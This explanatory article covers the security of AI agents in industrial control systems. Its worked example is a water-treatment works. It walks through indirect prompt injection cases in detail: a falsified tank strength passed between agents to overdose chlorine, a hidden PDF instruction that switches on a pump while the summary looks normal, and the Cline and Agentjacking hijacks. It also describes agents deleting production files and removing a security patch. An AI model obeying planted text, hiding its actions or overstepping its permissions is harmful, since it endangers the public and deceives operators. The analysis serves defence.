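# Security of AI agents in critical infrastructure and industrial control systems

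## Industrial control systems and the AI agents used in them

An industrial control system consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run a physical process, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the furnaces of a refinery. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). In 2025 and 2026, makers of these systems began to offer AI agents for them. In these programs, a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Some agents write the code that controllers run, others analyze plant data and advise the operator, and a few may act on the process without waiting for the operator.

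An attacker who can insert text into what an AI agent reads can sometimes make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. No current language model has been shown to be immune. This weakness matters more in a plant, where the agent may change how much chemical goes into the drinking water, than in an office, where it may leak a file. Whether the risk is acceptable in a plant depends on what lies between the agent and the equipment.

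### A water treatment works, one scan at a time

A hypothetical water treatment works disinfects drinking water with sodium hypochlorite, a stronger solution of the chemical in household bleach. The figures here are invented, but the arrangement is common. The main pipe carries 500 cubic metres of water an hour. A dosing pump injects hypochlorite from a storage tank, and an analyser further along the pipe measures how much chlorine remains in the water. The operators want 1 milligram per litre. Much less would let germs survive, and a large overdose could make people ill.

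A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer about the size of a shoebox, runs the pump. It repeats one short cycle many times a second. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, who built a test of attacks on real controllers, call it an input-compute-output scan in *PLCBench* (2026). At the works a scan goes like this:

1. **Input.** The PLC reads the flow meter (500 cubic metres an hour) and the analyser (0.8 milligrams per litre). From its own memory it fetches the operators' target, the setpoint, which is 1.0.
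2. **Compute.** One milligram per litre equals one gram per cubic metre, so the water needs 500 grams of chlorine an hour. The hypochlorite in the tank holds 125 grams per litre, and 500 ÷ 125 gives a pump rate of 4 litres an hour. The analyser reads low because some of the chlorine has reacted with matter in the water. The logic therefore raises the rate a little, to 4.4. Engineers have capped this correction at 20% either way.
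3. **Output.** The PLC sends the new rate to the pump and starts again.

The dosed water takes some minutes to reach the analyser, and by then the PLC has run thousands more scans.

The formula gives the right pump rate only if the numbers in the PLC's memory are correct. If someone changes the stored value for tank strength from 125 to 25 grams per litre, the formula gives 20 litres an hour, the fastest the pump can run. The analyser soon reads high, and the correction lowers the rate by its maximum of 20%, to 16 litres an hour. The water then receives 4 milligrams per litre, four times the target, even though the controller is working as programmed.

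Operators work from a screen that shows levels, flows and alarms and lets them start or stop the pump and move the setpoint within limits. The screen is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that gathers readings from the whole site and passes commands to the PLC. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to write the control logic and load it into the PLC. The workstation gives more power than the operator screen because whoever controls it can rewrite the formula, the setpoint limits and the 20% cap.

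The works also has a data historian, a database that stores every reading. Managers, maintenance planners and most AI tools use its data. A safety instrumented system, with its own analyser, logic and switch, cuts power to the dosing pump if chlorine exceeds 3 milligrams per litre, regardless of the PLC's commands.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which numbers systems by their distance from the process. The pump, flow meter and analyser are at level 0, the PLC is at level 1 and the operator screen is at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian and, in many plants, the engineering workstation. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which handle email, billing and purchasing. A machine's level indicates little about what it can do. An engineering workstation at level 3, for example, is two levels above the PLC but can replace everything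 the PLC runs.

### How OT differs from IT

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the standard American reference, defines OT by its interaction with the physical environment and sets out its distinct performance, reliability and safety requirements. An office can usually stop a server for an hour to install an update, but a waterworks has to keep water flowing, so availability and physical safety come before confidentiality. Its controllers may stay in service for twenty years or more. Patches wait for a planned shutdown, and some are never installed because the manufacturer has dropped the product or because nobody wants to retest a process that runs well.

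Many controllers also accept commands without checking who sent them. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common, is a clear example. A Modbus write request contains a device number, a code meaning "write", a register number and a value. It has no field for a password or the sender's identity, so any computer that can reach the PLC over the network can set the pump rate. Newer protocols add authentication, but old equipment often cannot use it. An intruder still has to find the right register, which slows an attack but does not prevent it. Zhou and colleagues point out that manufacturers label commands differently, so one PLC may list the pump command by name while another gives it only a register number.

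A language model takes seconds to answer, while a PLC scan lasts milliseconds, so the model cannot replace the PLC in the control loop. Agents instead work at a level above the PLC, where they influence the setpoint, logic, configuration or sensor values it uses. At the example works, changing any of these changes the dose.

### What an AI agent does

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model works in a loop. It reads its task and the history so far, then selects one action, such as a database query. An ordinary program around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the history, which the model uses to choose its next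 action. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit.

An operator at a water treatment works might ask such an agent why the chlorine alarm sounded at 3:00 a.m. The agent queries the historian and finds that the analyser's reading froze at 2:40. It then finds a technician's note in the maintenance log that the analyser was overdue for cleaning, and drafts a work order. If the same agent also had a tool that writes setpoints, it might change the chlorine dose, so what the agent can do to the plant depends on its tools, even when the model is the same.

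An AI agent's model receives a technician's note as text, in the same stream as the operator's question. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to treat text it reads as an instruction. The attack is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads while working. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the hijacked agent acts with the permissions its operator gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) calls this the "confused deputy" pattern. An agent's exploitability is the chance that an attacker with specified access and a specified number of attempts makes it do something its operator forbids.

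### Where agents sit, on paper and in products

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance matches uses of AI to Purdue levels. It places predictive machine learning, which uses numerical data, at levels 0 to 3. Language models "typically" belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This separation is reassuring because a model that only reads copies of plant data has no path back to the equipment. The agencies left room for change by listing AI that supports operators' decisions at level 3 and forecasting devices with built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control".

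Products from 2026 reach lower levels than the typical case. Siemens sells a coding agent that connects to TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. In March, Honeywell (2026) launched an assistant for control-room operators, built on Honeywell's control system. In June it followed with a larger platform, Experion Cognition, whose small language model runs on dedicated level 3 hardware, with level 2 as an option, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). A module for Ignition, a widely used SCADA platform, connects plant data to outside language models, and the maker's forum post *MCP Module Early Access* explains how to set it up.

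Other roles are closer to office work. Rockwell Automation (2026), a large American maker of controllers, announced a partnership with the AI firm Augury to link machine-health findings to maintenance work. Xylem Vue, a software platform for water utilities, is developing agents that act under human supervision (Water Online, *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance*, 1 December 2026). For intrusion response, CISA lists "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems" at levels 4 and 5 but names no product.

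The table sets out these roles. Where a maker gives no Purdue level, the entry is inferred from the systems the agent connects to.

| Role | What the agent reads | What it can change | Purdue level | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing PLC code, operator screens and device settings | The existing project, electrical design files, device spreadsheets, engineers' descriptions | Project files directly; the PLC indirectly, once someone loads the project | 2–3, with effects at 1 | On sale after pilots (Siemens) |
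| General assistant connected to SCADA | Live values, databases, project files | Whatever the engineers' own scripts allow | 2–3, with the model often outside the plant | Unsupported early access (Inductive Automation) |
| Answering and warning operators | Live and past process data | Nothing directly; the operator's decisions indirectly | 2–3 | On sale after pilots (Honeywell) |
| Handling abnormal conditions | Process data, written procedures | The value used for a faulty sensor; automated work instructions | 3, possibly 2 | Pilots of components (Control Global) |
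| Supporting water operators | Operational data, staff knowledge | Actions that a person supervises | 3–4 | In development (Water Online) |
| Planning maintenance | Machine-health data, production context | Work orders, and so which equipment is out of service | 3–4 | Partnership announced (Rockwell Automation) |
| Responding to intrusions | OT and IT network data | Connections and accounts, if it may block them | 4–5 | Example use, no plant named (CISA) |
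| Unapproved assistant on an engineer's laptop | Files, email and open sessions on the laptop | Anything the logged-in engineer can change | 4 by location, 1–3 by reach | Hypothetical cases, no count |

### Agents that write control code

Coding agents are the best documented of the AI agents used in industrial control systems. Siemens put its Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale on 20 April 2026. The agent reads a project's existing blocks and parameters, breaks a task into steps, checks its own output and repeats until the work is ready for an engineer to review. The feature list on Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, covers PLC code, test logic, operator screens, drive parameters and network configuration, but does not mention loading a finished program into a controller. Even if an engineer always does the loading, the agent has indirect write access to level 1 because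 the engineer loads files the agent produced.

The agent now also reads a wider range of material. In June Siemens enabled it to import electrical design files and to build a whole project from a plain-language description of a machine, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Takes AI for the Physical World to the Next Level* (2026). Electrical design files often come from another department or firm. At the example works, the agent could turn a contractor's wiring file for a new dosing skid into PLC tags, the named values that the control logic uses.

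The extent of adoption is harder to establish. In April Siemens said it had "piloted" the agent with over 100 companies in 19 countries. By June its announcement described the same number of companies and countries as "using" it, and "up to 80 percent higher solution quality" had lost its "up to". Siemens' Hungarian release *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) goes further, saying that the tool independently designs, programs and monitors automation tasks. The customer accounts are more modest and more useful. Prism Systems, an American firm, used the agent to create, modify and import control code. CASMT, which builds production lines for electric vehicles in China, used it on a line for braking systems, and ANDRITZ Metals used it for code and documentation. None of the three is a water or power utility, though two of them build equipment that other companies run.

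Rockwell Automation's *AI orchestrated factory design at Hannover Messe* describes a trade-fair demonstration in which an AI assistant works with a simulated factory and a cloud-based platform for writing controller programs. The control logic is developed entirely outside the plant.

The Ignition module shows most clearly what engineers do when a vendor lets them build their own tools for AI models. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools and data. Inductive Automation (2025), Ignition's maker, announced the module as a way to give AI systems access to plant data, databases, configuration and design tools. The early-access version contains no ready-made tools. Each engineer writes scripts and decides which ones the model may call, and the sample configuration exposes every script in a project unless the engineer restricts it. About 75%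 of those who answered the download survey were control or automation engineers. Around 80% wanted agents to help with project development, and about 75% used Claude Desktop, a general assistant that runs on an ordinary computer. The respondents were enthusiasts who sought out an experimental module, so the figures are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. One of them posted a home-made set of tools on the forum and warned against using it in production.

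Others have filled the gap. Socket's *ignition-mcp* listing describes a third-party package with 43 tools that let an assistant browse and write live values, query alarms and deploy operator screens. It is read-only until the user enables writing. The package is niche, with 184 downloads a week, but it shows that a general-purpose assistant now needs only a package, an access key and a changed setting to adjust a pump's setpoint.

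### Agents that advise or act during operation

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, launched in March, warns operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it, and Honeywell reports that its predictions came five to ten minutes ahead of alarms on average. IoT M2M Council's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* adds that the tool uses large language models to analyse site data and advise staff. This puts language models in control rooms, well below level 4. An assistant like this makes no changes itself, but a false warning of low chlorine could still lead an operator to raise the dose.

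Experion Cognition goes a step further, but its publicity overstates how far. In the June announcement from Honeywell (2026), the head of the company's process automation business says the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production". But the same announcement describes a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, whose owner will then "assess opportunities" for wider use. Honeywell planned to release the platform commercially in the third quarter of 2026. Control Global lists three earlier trials of individual components: alarm guidance at Chevron, predictive alerts at TotalEnergies, and agents for faulty sensors and process anomalies at ADNOC Gas in late 2025.

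Although the platform is called autonomous, its language model does most of its work before the agents run, according to Honeywell's offering manager, Colin Hams. It turns a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions, or questions engineers where no procedure exists, and the plant's experts verify each result before operators can use it. One of the agents follows fixed rules and another applies machine learning to past data. The model has no internet connection, which closes one route for an attacker, but an attacker could still edit the written procedures it reads.

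The platform also allows some closed-loop action, which doesn't need an operator's approval. In Hams's example, the system replaces a drifting sensor's value with a calculated one. The PLC at the example plant doses according to the analyser, so if the substitute value is 0.5 when the water contains 1.0, the PLC raises the pump rate until it reaches the 20% cap. Permission to replace a sensor value is therefore a form of write access, and here its effect depends on the cap that an engineer set.

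Researchers have sketched designs in which a language model proposes the control action itself. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a model receives predicted tank levels and estimated times to failure for a water treatment process, then proposes how much to drain and for how long. Its prompt includes passages from the plant manual, and the system compares each proposal with alternatives. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), a model plans the recovery from a fault, and a separate validator, based on rules or simulation, checks every proposal before it reaches the equipment. Both are research frameworks, and neither is evidence that a language model chooses control actions in any working plant.

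The closest real counterpart to the example works is Hampton Roads Sanitation District, a wastewater utility in Virginia. It operates 14 treatment plants and has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, according to Xylem's *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*. Xylem sells technology to such utilities and presents the district as a model customer. Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations* (2026) describes a cautious approach to automation for Xylem's own platform, starting with advisory systems and automating more as trust grows.

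News that "AI" doses a chemical can also refer to a reinforcement learning controller rather than an agent built on a language model. The product in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* learns from operating data which settings work best. A controller of that kind can fail or be attacked through manipulated readings, but it doesn't take written instructions, so planted text can't affect it.

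Other sectors are moving in the same direction as water, but there is less detail about them. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop and that some are "exploring" agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT, so he has a good view of the field but also a commercial interest in arguing that visibility must come first.

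### Agents nobody approved

A plant can also end up with an agent it did not buy. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, acknowledges that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their OT but argues that this protects them less than managers think. An assistant on an engineer's laptop runs inside the engineer's logged-in session, so it can reach the SCADA screens or a remote-access portal if the session can.

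The article is an opinion piece and its two cases are hypothetical, but both begin with routine IT problems. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster. The agent deletes large unused files, including production records on a shared plant drive that the engineer had open remotely. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update and takes an agent's advice to remove the update, which also removes the fix for a serious security flaw. Neither case involves an attacker, but one who could insert text into either agent's input would be able to affect the same systems through it.

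Evidence on how common this is remains poor. The Ignition survey shows that some control engineers already run a general assistant on their own computers and want to use it for plant projects, but those engineers had volunteered for an AI trial. At the example works, the laptop of most concern belongs to the engineer who maintains the dosing logic. It holds email and suppliers' manuals, and has a remote connection to the engineering workstation. The equipment inventory lists the laptop at level 4, as an office machine, but no inventory would list an assistant installed on it. A works that bans agents from its control network would still have to find out what runs on the machines that log in to that network.

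## How an attacker takes over an agent through what it reads

When an operator asks the water works' agent a question, the model behind it receives several pages of text. The agent's standing rules come first, then the question, then whatever the agent's tools have returned so far, such as historian readings, a technician's note or a page of the pump manual. The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. If the predicted tokens form a tool call, the program around the model runs the tool.

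Nothing in this procedure ties the tool call to the operator's question. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a sentence in the pump manual that reads like an instruction can make an unwanted tool call more likely. An indirect prompt injection takes four steps:

1. The attacker places text in something the agent will read.
2. The agent fetches the text during ordinary work, and the text joins the sequence.
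3. The model produces a tool call that follows the planted text.
4. The surrounding program runs the call with the operator's permissions.

The attacker has to do only the first step. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs only a place to put text, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and does not need access to the conversation between the user and the agent.

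### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token and has no separate channel for data. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

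As a partial substitute, developers put markers around each stretch of text to label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to obey the first two and treat tool output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity as it processed identical text under different labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave the model text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output. Across four models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% that this was user text, which means the style of the text outweighed its label in the models' internal activity.

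This misreading also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied only the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time in the group the classifier rated least like user text, and 70% in the group it rated most like user text. They applied the classifier only to open models of moderate size, so larger commercial models may differ internally. But a related attack, which imitates a model's own reasoning, also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

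*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) reports that commercial models now block most direct commands planted in security logs. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to training on known attack patterns, which would explain why a new phrasing can still get through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which all 13 models followed planted instructions in at least some attempts.

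Text planted in industrial documents may work best when it looks like a routine correction. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models perform tasks such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders. Some of the planted text told the model to ignore its task, and some presented a false value as a correction. The false corrections worked best in all six tasks. A Claude Sonnet model that ignored almost every other kind of planted text still accepted 45% of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that models accept these corrections because they resemble normal use, in which people often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs changing. The documents were synthetic, and in half the trials the text was at the end of the prompt instead of inside a document, so the figures don't give the rate for a real plant. The results still suggest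 that a filter looking for suspicious commands would miss the type of text most likely to change a value such as a dose.

### The confused deputy

The problem in step 4 is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

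A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, the problem arose because a compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the system directory, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy is for customers to pass the permission along with the file, so that the compiler can't use its own by accident.

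An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler. The contractor who wrote a pump manual is not allowed to change a setpoint, but an agent that reads the manual may be. Hardy's remedy helps less here because the model still chooses which of its permissions to use, based on text that may include the contractor's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools can do.

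The equipment further down can't catch the mistake, because many controllers don't check who sent a command, and those that do would find the agent's valid credentials. ASD's ACSC warns that the audit log will also look legitimate, since it records a trusted agent using its own account. The operator may not notice either. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final reply showed no sign of them. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. At the water works, the equivalent would be a shift report that omits a chlorine alarm.

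### What a plant's agents read, and who can write it

Most of the text that reaches an agent in a plant comes from people who would never be given a login to the control system. The table lists the main entry points. The levels show where plants usually keep each kind of text, though this varies by site.

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Usual Purdue level |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and data sheets | Manufacturers, contractors, anyone who can alter a download site | 4, with copies at 3 |
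| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | 4–5 |
| Work orders and maintenance notes | Technicians, planners, contractors, other agents | 3–4 |
| Alarm and tag descriptions | Control engineers, system integrators, suppliers of imported design files | 2–3 |
| Log entries | Staff, devices, and outsiders whose input a system records | Created at 1–5, collected at 3–4 |
| Code libraries | Equipment makers, open-source developers, colleagues | From outside through 4, used at 3 |
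| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker, anyone who can publish an update to it | 3–4, wherever the agent runs |
| Stored memory | The agent, drawing on anything it read earlier | 3–4, with the agent |
| Output of other agents | Anyone who can write what those agents read | 3–4 |

Log entries are a less obvious risk than emails or manuals because machines write them, but machines often copy outside text into their logs. A server that records failed logins, for example, may store the user name that the visitor typed, so someone without a password can write a line that an agent will later read. Coding agents have already proved vulnerable to a similar attack. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reported in June that researchers at Tenet Security had found a way to trick such agents into running arbitrary code. According to Darinor's *Agentjacking*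 (2026), the attack took a single fake error record, sent through a public address to Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex read the record and carried out the "fix" it contained.

Alarm and tag descriptions are the closest of these texts to the physical process. A tag description is a short comment, such as "chlorine analyser, outlet main", that helps people identify a value. If a coding agent imports a contractor's electrical design file, as Siemens' agent can, the contractor's comments may become part of the PLC project and stay there for years after the contractor has left. A firewall between levels 3 and 4 would not block the comments, because they arrived inside a file that the engineers wanted.

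Tool descriptions and stored memory are part of the agent itself. Every tool comes with a short description of its purpose, which the model reads to decide which tool to call. ASD's ACSC notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so whoever writes the description has some influence over the choice. Memory makes an attack last longer. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that stored memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. If an agent has saved a false tank strength as a fact about the site, deleting the source document does not remove the error.

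An email arrives at level 4 or 5, but its text can reach level 1 if each program along the way passes it on.

### From a contractor's document to the chlorine dose

Suppose the works in the example has two agents, neither of which can write to the PLC. A maintenance agent reads documents from suppliers and files work orders. A coding agent reads the work orders that concern control logic and prepares the changes for an engineer to load.

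An attacker intercepts a contractor's service report on the dosing equipment and changes the stated strength of future hypochlorite deliveries from 125 grams of chlorine per litre to 25. The maintenance agent summarizes the report and files a work order to update the tank strength. The coding agent finds the order in the works' own maintenance system, in the usual format, and changes the stored value from 125 to 25. An engineer compares the new program with the work order, sees that they match and loads it. The tank still holds the stronger solution, so the PLC's formula gives five times the volume needed. The capped correction reduces this by 20%, so the water still receives four times the intended dose.

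The false figure gained credibility each time it was passed on. It was a contractor's statement in the service report, looked like the works' own decision in the work order, and was an approved change in the new program. The coding agent never read the contractor's report, so barring that agent from reading outside documents would not have prevented the error.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) showed an attack spreading between agents in this way, although in an office setting. In the test system, a central agent passed a user's questions to one agent that searched a staff database and another that sent emails. The attacker could write only to the public part of the database, and planted text there in a field for department names. When a user with higher privileges asked a harmless question about an employee, the database agent read the planted text and collected everyone's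 social security numbers. It then returned a message that led the central agent to have them emailed to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed and kept the attacker from querying the private table directly, but the database agent could read it with the privileged user's permissions. Four of the five models tested fell for at least one version of the attack.

The works could break the chain in several places, the earliest being the maintenance agent. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A contractor can't order changes to the dosing logic, so an agent that has just read a contractor's report couldn't either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that untrusted text must not be able to trigger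 any consequential action. This would be less convenient for the works, because a planner would have to file the work order that the agent had drafted.

The works could also restrict what passes between the two agents. If the work order has room only for an equipment number, a date and a tank strength, instructions in the contractor's report can't reach the coding agent through it. But a false tank strength of 25 would still pass, because it is a valid number. Stopping a false value requires a second source of information, which Watson and colleagues also recommend for systems that generate industrial documents. Here, an operator can easily take a sample from the tank and measure its strength before the engineer loads the new program.

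If nobody does this, the safety instrumented system still shuts off the pump, because its analyser measures the water and doesn't depend on the service report, the work order or the PLC program.

### Other attacks with the same result

An attacker could cause the same overdose without injecting any text, by jailbreaking the agent. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and words a request so that the model breaks its own rules, as when an operator talks the agent into exceeding a dosing limit. Screening suppliers' documents would not prevent this, but limiting what each user's session can do would help. Sometimes the user does not need a trick. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

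An attacker can also poison the data a developer uses to train the model, before the plant buys the agent. The resulting behaviour is part of the model in every session. Clearing the agent's inbox or memory doesn't remove it, so the plant would need a different model.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't have to deceive the model. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys, and anyone who copies a key can send commands in the agent's name. Replacing the key ends this attack, but an agent hijacked through planted text would keep following that text under its new key.

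Agent software can also have ordinary programming errors. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four major coding agents that researchers disclosed in September 2026. The agents were supposed to install only a specific, reviewed version of a plugin, but they never checked that the code they received matched it. A programmer can fix an error like this by adding the missing check, but prompt injection has no comparable fix.

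### Documented hijacks

Real attacks often combine these methods. The best-documented case involved Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, it set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it. Cline concedes in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

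The agent could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published new versions each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then put altered files in their place. When the nightly job loaded them, the attacker would get the keys for publishing Cline's software.

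Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful reply. Khan published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. But the company deleted the wrong key when replacing its keys. On 17 February someone used the exposed key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no sign that the intruder had taken user data.

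The evidence for that first step, the injection, is circumstantial, though LWN presents it as fact in its headline. In *Clinejection*, Khan (writing as adnanthekhan, 2026) reproduced the injection in a copy of Cline's repository, and it worked in every test. Khan also found signs that someone had tampered with the real cache between 31 January and 3 February, but calls the bug-sorting agent only "the most obvious path" for the intruder and says the actual route is unclear. It is certain that the flaw existed and that someone misused a publishing key. The intruder probably got that key by hijacking the agent, but this is unproved.

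A plant could make Cline's mistake without giving any agent write access to a PLC. A maintenance agent might have read-only access to control projects but save its reports in the shared folder from which the engineering workstation loads code libraries. If the agent can also run commands, an attacker who hijacks it can replace one of those libraries.

In a second case, the firm Forever Security stopped an attack on a coding agent before any code ran. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) relays the firm's October report of a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file had a name that coding agents look for when they start, because developers use such files to give them standing instructions. It told the agent to install a known malicious package. The firm couldn't determine how the file had got there. Similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code in the firm's own tests. Planted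 text also works in tools for managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported in July that hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps could lead a coding agent to open sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

The nearest public example for industrial plants is a demonstration from July 2025. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet (2025) connected a general-purpose assistant to a mock-up of a Siemens SCADA system, using a freely available package that could read and write tags. When asked to summarize an emailed PDF that contained hidden text, the assistant wrote a normal summary and also switched on a pump. No confirmation appeared because the scenario assumed that the engineer had earlier clicked "always accept" for changes to tags. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, is now several generations old, and the damaged machines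 in the accompanying story are fictional.

As of December 2026, no public report appears to describe an attacker hijacking an operator's own AI agent in a working plant. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few plants have run such agents for long and operators seldom publish details of intrusions. Operators could also mistake a hijack for an error by the agent or an engineer, since the log would show an authorized account making a permitted change.

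## How often attacks on agents succeed

There are no public cases from working plants, so researchers use tests to estimate how often attacks succeed. A tester inserts instructions into material that an agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary task and checks whether it follows them. The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that worked or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

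An attack's success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In July 2026, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against the model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic, the model's maker, reported that 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but that at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 33%. For a plant, the first figure is the better guide to the risk from a stray malicious document, and the second to the risk from a persistent attacker.

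### The latest results

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of planted texts that worked in its public hacking competitions. The September 2026 version uses 1,804 of them in 37 scenarios, in which agents write code, call tools or use a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of hijacking that model with one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was hijacked within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

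Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests and built the benchmark with the American and British governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without its special defences against prompt injection. But Anthropic's filters for cyber and biology requests stayed on, and in 23% of the runs they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference to the result, since attacks succeeded in 1 of the older model's 1,653 runs and 4 of Fable 5.1's 5,471.

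OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol are a month newer. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Direct injections therefore succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect ones 2.87%, almost 300 times as often. An agent that reads contractors' documents mainly faces indirect injection. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used Gray Swan's attacks, so the 2.87% should not be compared with Fable 5.1's 0.1%.

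The measured rate for the same model can also change between tests. In July, on an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model in its series, were 3.1% and 20.0%, so a single attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, and the rates for Opus 5 had risen to 0.4% and 4.8%. The switch to an older model for some requests was also new in September and may account for part of the rise. A plant that bought an agent in July based on the 2.0% rate would have relied on a figure less than half the one published two months later.

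### The competition behind the benchmark

The attacks in the benchmark are derived from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by writing text to hijack 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the rates are out of date, but the competition is still the best public source on how people find attacks that work.

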